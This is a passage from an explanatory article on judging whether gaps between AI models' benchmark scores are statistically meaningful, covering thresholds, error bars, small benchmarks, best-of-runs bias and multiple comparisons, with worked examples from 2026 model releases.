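| Unlimited | 0 | 0.64 |

With 500 tasks, an average score of 75% and five runs per model, the rule's threshold of 3.8 points falls to 1.4 points for a claim about these tasks and 2.8 points for a claim about similar tasks. A two-point gap would show that one model does better on this benchmark, but not that it would do better on another 500 similar tasks. Even a gap above 2.8 points doesn't rule out faulty tasks or contamination, which can favor one model without making it more capable.

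A gap below the threshold doesn't show that two models are equal. With one run each on the same 500 tasks, a measured gap of one point has a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 4.8 points, so the leading model could be nearly three points worse or nearly five points better. A true difference of two points would go undetected about 82% of the time. Two models can be called practically equal only if the whole interval lies within a range the reader considers negligible. If that range is one point either way and accuracy is 75%, this requires more than 7,200 questions with one run per model, even when the measured gap is zero.

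### Close and wide gaps in 2026 results

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reproduces the company's results table, which includes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. With access to tools such as web search, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and its predecessor Fable 5 scored 63.8%.

With one run per model, the rule's threshold is 1.9 points, so the 1.2-point gap is not a detectable difference. Equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 21% of the time (z = 1.25). Averaging more runs could change that conclusion. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), most of the scores in Anthropic's June system card for Fable 5, the company's report on testing the model, were averages of five runs. If these two scores were also five-run averages, the threshold for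 two models from one developer would be about 1.2 points, the same as the gap. A reader therefore can't classify this gap without knowing the number of runs.

Without tools, the same two models scored 60.9% and 57.8%. That 3.1-point gap has a z-score of about 3.2 even with one run each, so it's much better evidence of an improvement.

Fable 5.1 has a much wider lead on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests how well models carry out scientific investigations in a computer terminal. It scored 52.6%, and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 29.0%. Zeeb gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. If we use 4.5 points for both models and make no adjustment for pairing, the 23.6-point gap has a standard error of 6.4 points and a z-score of 3.7.

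If those standard errors came only from repeated runs, they would leave out data noise. The rule can be turned around to check whether that matters:

questions needed = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / gap²

The formula uses the gap as a fraction, so 23.6 points is 0.236. For that gap it gives about 17 tasks, or 34 if pairing removed no noise. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap this wide unless the benchmark is tiny.

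The same formula helps when an announcement gives scores without the number of questions. The next table applies it to results Franzen reports from the November 2026 release of Claude Fable 5.2, comparing that model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The last column uses the multiplier of 0.74 for five runs.

| Benchmark | Scores | Questions needed, one run each | Questions needed, five runs each |
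|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Fable 49.1%, Astra 42.8% | 240 | 130 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Fable 69.9%, Astra 65.5% | 430 | 240 |
| AutomationBench | Carbon 53.9%, Fable 51.4% | 1,530 | 840 |

Fable's lead on FrontierCode would be significant on a benchmark of moderate size. Carbon's lead on AutomationBench would need a large one.

Mercor, a company that runs its own evaluations, compared the original version of Fable 5 with a re-release that had extra safeguards. On the 480 tasks of its APEX-Agents benchmark, the average score fell from 43.6% to 43.3%. That 0.3-point drop is well below the rule's threshold of 4.4 points for one run, and Mercor describes the result as mostly unchanged. If each version was run only once, the real drop could be more than four points, but judging by the reported figures, Mercor appears to have made several attempts per task, which would narrow that range.

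On Mercor's software benchmark, APEX-SWE, scores for finding faults from a system's monitoring data fell from 69.7% to 50.3%, while scores for connecting software systems fell only from 61.3% to 59.3%. The unrounded figures fit 100 tasks of each kind with three attempts per task. The threshold for a single run on 100 tasks is about 9.6 points, so only the first drop is significant. To show that the safeguards hurt one kind of task more than the other, a reader has to test the difference between the two drops. That difference is 17.3 points, with a standard error of about 6.9 and a z-score of 2.5, so it is also significant.

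### Differences that are not chance

Two scores in the same row of a results table may come from different test conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public leaderboards. Franzen reports that in the November comparison on FrontierCode, Fable 5.2 ran at its "Xhigh" effort setting and Carbon at "Medium". Effort settings control how much a model works on a task. A standard error doesn't account for this difference in settings, however many tasks or runs there are.

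Safeguards can have a similar effect. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same underlying model. Zeeb attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's cybersecurity safeguards intervened. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much a score can depend on how such cases are counted. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, other Claude models took over when Fable refused to continue. Fable scored 85.0% if those attempts could count as successes and 79.0% if they all counted as failures. A buyer may care about the lower figure because it describes what the product does without help, but it doesn't measure what the underlying model can do.

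### What published error bars mean

Many results still have no error bars, and those that do often lack an explanation of what the bars represent. Only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that Scale AI's leaderboard called its bars only a "range" and that Epoch AI labeled its bars as standard errors in just two views of the data. The evaluation organization METR clearly labeled its bars as 95% confidence intervals.

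Anthropic labeled one set of results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo points out that this doesn't make clear whether the bars show standard errors or confidence intervals. The words "within problems" suggest that the company resampled the answers to each problem and kept the problems fixed. If so, the bars include prediction noise but not data noise.

The table shows how to use three common kinds of error bar. "Length" means the distance from the score to one end of the bar. The first two rows assume that each model was run once on the same questions. They also rely on Wang's rule that the gap has about the same standard error as each score.

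| Error bar | Noise included | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval calculated from the score and N | Total noise in one score | About one length |
| One standard error calculated from the score and N | Total noise in one score | About two lengths |
| 95% interval calculated from repeated runs | Prediction noise only | About 1.4 lengths, for a claim about these questions only |

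Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 used unpaired intervals. Wang notes that these intervals add no information, because anyone can calculate them from the accuracy and the number of questions.

Terminal-Bench used the third kind, according to Wang, who considers it incorrect because it omits data noise. After five runs of the Apex agent discussed earlier, a 95% interval based only on variation between runs would extend 1.5 points on either side of the score, compared with about 10 points if data noise were included. Some of that data noise would cancel in a comparison with a similar agent.

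Arawjo mainly objects to error bars of one standard error, which are about half as long as 95% intervals. These bars cover the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume they almost always do. For a single model's score, the 95% interval is the better choice.

For a comparison on shared questions, one-standard-error bars happen to work better than 95% bars. If two one-standard-error bars just touch, the z-score is 1.41 for independent scores, which chance alone would exceed 16% of the time, and 2 under Wang's rule, almost exactly the usual threshold. If two 95% bars just touch, the z-score is 2.8 for independent scores, which chance alone would exceed about 0.6% of the time, and 3.9 under Wang's rule. Readers comparing 95% intervals for single runs can therefore simply check whether one model's score lies outside the other's interval, rather than whether the two intervals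 overlap.

### Why one bar per model is not enough

The standard error of a gap depends on how similar the two models are, which one model's error bar can't show. Suppose three models each score about 50% on 500 questions, with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the single-run scores of the first two models correlate at 0.7 across questions, a gap of 3.4 points between them is significant. If the third model's scores correlate with theirs at only 0.3, it needs a gap of 5.2 points with either of them. A four-point gap would therefore be significant between the first two models but not between the third and either of them, even though all three error bars are the same length.

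Wang found few such surprises among real models that answered each question once, so the rule of thumb is useful. A single error bar per model becomes less reliable when scores are averages of many runs, because most of the remaining noise then comes from the questions, and how much of it cancels depends on which two models are compared. In the earlier 500-question example, unlimited runs would lower the threshold to 0.5 points for two checkpoints from related training runs, but only to 2.8 points for models from different developers.

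Leaderboards based on head-to-head votes have a related problem. They often use Elo, a chess rating system that converts each player's wins and losses into one number. Wang points out that the gap between two models' ratings reflects their contests against all other models as well as against each other.

EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives ratings from the AA-3D leaderboard, where models build interactive scenes for 55 tasks. Fable 5.2 had a rating of 1,271, with a 95% interval from 1,246 to 1,297. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,204, with an interval from 1,176 to 1,232, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,202.

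If the errors in the ratings are independent, two models need to be about 38 points apart for the difference to be detectable. Fable's 67-point lead over Sonnet is well above that, and on the usual Elo scale it means winning about 60% of contests. Sonnet's two-point lead over Opus means winning 50.3% and is far too small to detect. We can use the intervals to judge whether Fable's lead would hold on another 55 tasks only if they account for the choice of tasks, which intervals computed by resampling only the votes do not.

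### Very small benchmarks

The formulas so far assume that chance errors follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when there are few questions. Bowyer and colleagues argued in 2025 that evaluators should avoid this assumption for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case where a model answers all 30 questions in a contest correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's success rate were certain to be 100%. An exact calculation gives a 95% interval from about 88% to 100%.

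For a gap between two single runs, the exact version of the sign test avoids the approximation. It treats each disagreement as a coin toss. Suppose model A solves 14 of 30 questions and model B solves 20. That 20-point gap exceeds the rule's threshold of 17.7 points. But if only B was right on seven questions and only A on one, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 7% of the time, so the gap is not significant under the exact test.

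The sign test also gives a minimum significant gap that can be calculated without question-level data. A gap of five questions can never be significant at the 5% level, because even if the models disagree on only those five questions and all five favor the same model, the probability of a split that lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. A gap of six questions can be significant, but only if no disagreements favor the other model. Two single runs therefore have to differ by at least 20 points on a 30-question benchmark, or 6.7 points on an 89-task benchmark, for the gap to be significant.

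### Do very hard tasks excuse a small benchmark?

Many leading agent benchmarks have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and some have fewer than 100. Wang considers the possible defense that nobody can solve a very hard task by guessing. Even a single success on a famous open problem is convincing evidence.

Wang answers that such a success is very informative because it was so unlikely. On most problems of this kind, models are expected to fail, so a failure reveals almost nothing. A task that a model has a 50% chance of solving provides one bit of information on average, while a task with a 1% chance provides 0.08 bits. If models solve these tasks often enough for a benchmark to compare the models, the usual statistical standards apply.

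The argument is sound for comparisons, but a single success is still evidence of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. These results are enough to show that the models can sometimes do such work, but not how often they would succeed on other open problems or whether a rival would do better. If one model solved three of 20 very hard tasks and another solved one, the gap could easily be due to chance.

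Wang also compares benchmarks with job interviews, where a few hard problems can reveal a lot because the interviewer sees how the candidate solves them. A benchmark usually scores hours of an agent's work only as right or wrong. Wang concludes that benchmarks will probably need to extract more information from each task if they keep getting smaller and harder.

### The best of several runs

Everything so far assumes that the developer reports a typical run or an average. If the developer runs the benchmark several times and publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high on average. Assuming normally distributed errors, the expected excess is 0.56 times the prediction standard error for the best of two runs, 1.16 times for the best of five, and 1.54 times for the best of ten.

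For a coding agent with 1.5 points of prediction noise on SWE-bench Verified, the best score from five runs would overstate the average by about 1.7 points. For the DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen-1.5B, the best score from ten runs on AIME 2024 would be about 7.4 points above its average. An ordinary error bar doesn't show this bias, which favors the developer.

Choosing the best prompt, checkpoint or effort setting on the same benchmark creates a similar bias. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) points out that Fable scored 49.1% on FrontierCode at the Xhigh setting and 45.7% at the more expensive Max setting. The company used the higher score in its comparison with rivals. The Max setting may really be worse for these tasks, but with one run per setting, a 3.4-point gap would need about 830 tasks to be significant.

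### Comparing many models at once

The threshold of 1.96 standard errors is meant for two models that the reader chose before seeing the results. A leaderboard of ten models contains 45 pairs, and if all ten models were equally good, about two pairs would have a gap above that threshold by chance. Someone who looks for the largest gap therefore needs a higher threshold. The next table uses Tukey's range test, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among all the pairs at 5% and assumes every gap has the same standard error.

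| Models on the leaderboard | Standard errors needed | Gap needed with 500 questions at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 3.8 points |
| 5 | 2.73 | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 3.16 | 6.1 points |
| 20 | 3.54 | 6.9 points |

If two equally good models take 15 independent benchmarks, there is a 54% chance that at least one gap will be statistically significant at the 5% level. A single impressive result in a launch table is therefore weak evidence that one model is better if the reader picked it out for being impressive.

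Small gaps can still add up to good evidence if they consistently favor the same model. Wang suggests calculating a z-score for each benchmark, adding them, and dividing by the square root of the number of benchmarks. Five benchmarks with a z-score of 1 each give a combined z-score of 2.24, which is significant although none of the five is significant alone. Wang prefers this to averaging the raw scores, because averaging a benchmark of about 100 questions with one of about 10,000 can add more noise than information.

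Even without standard errors, a consistent lead across benchmarks is some evidence that one model is better. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Opus 5 on all seven benchmarks in the table that Zeeb reproduces. If the two models were equally good and the benchmarks were independent, one of them would lead on all seven about 1.6% of the time. The true probability is harder to judge, because several of the benchmarks test similar skills and Anthropic chose which ones to include.
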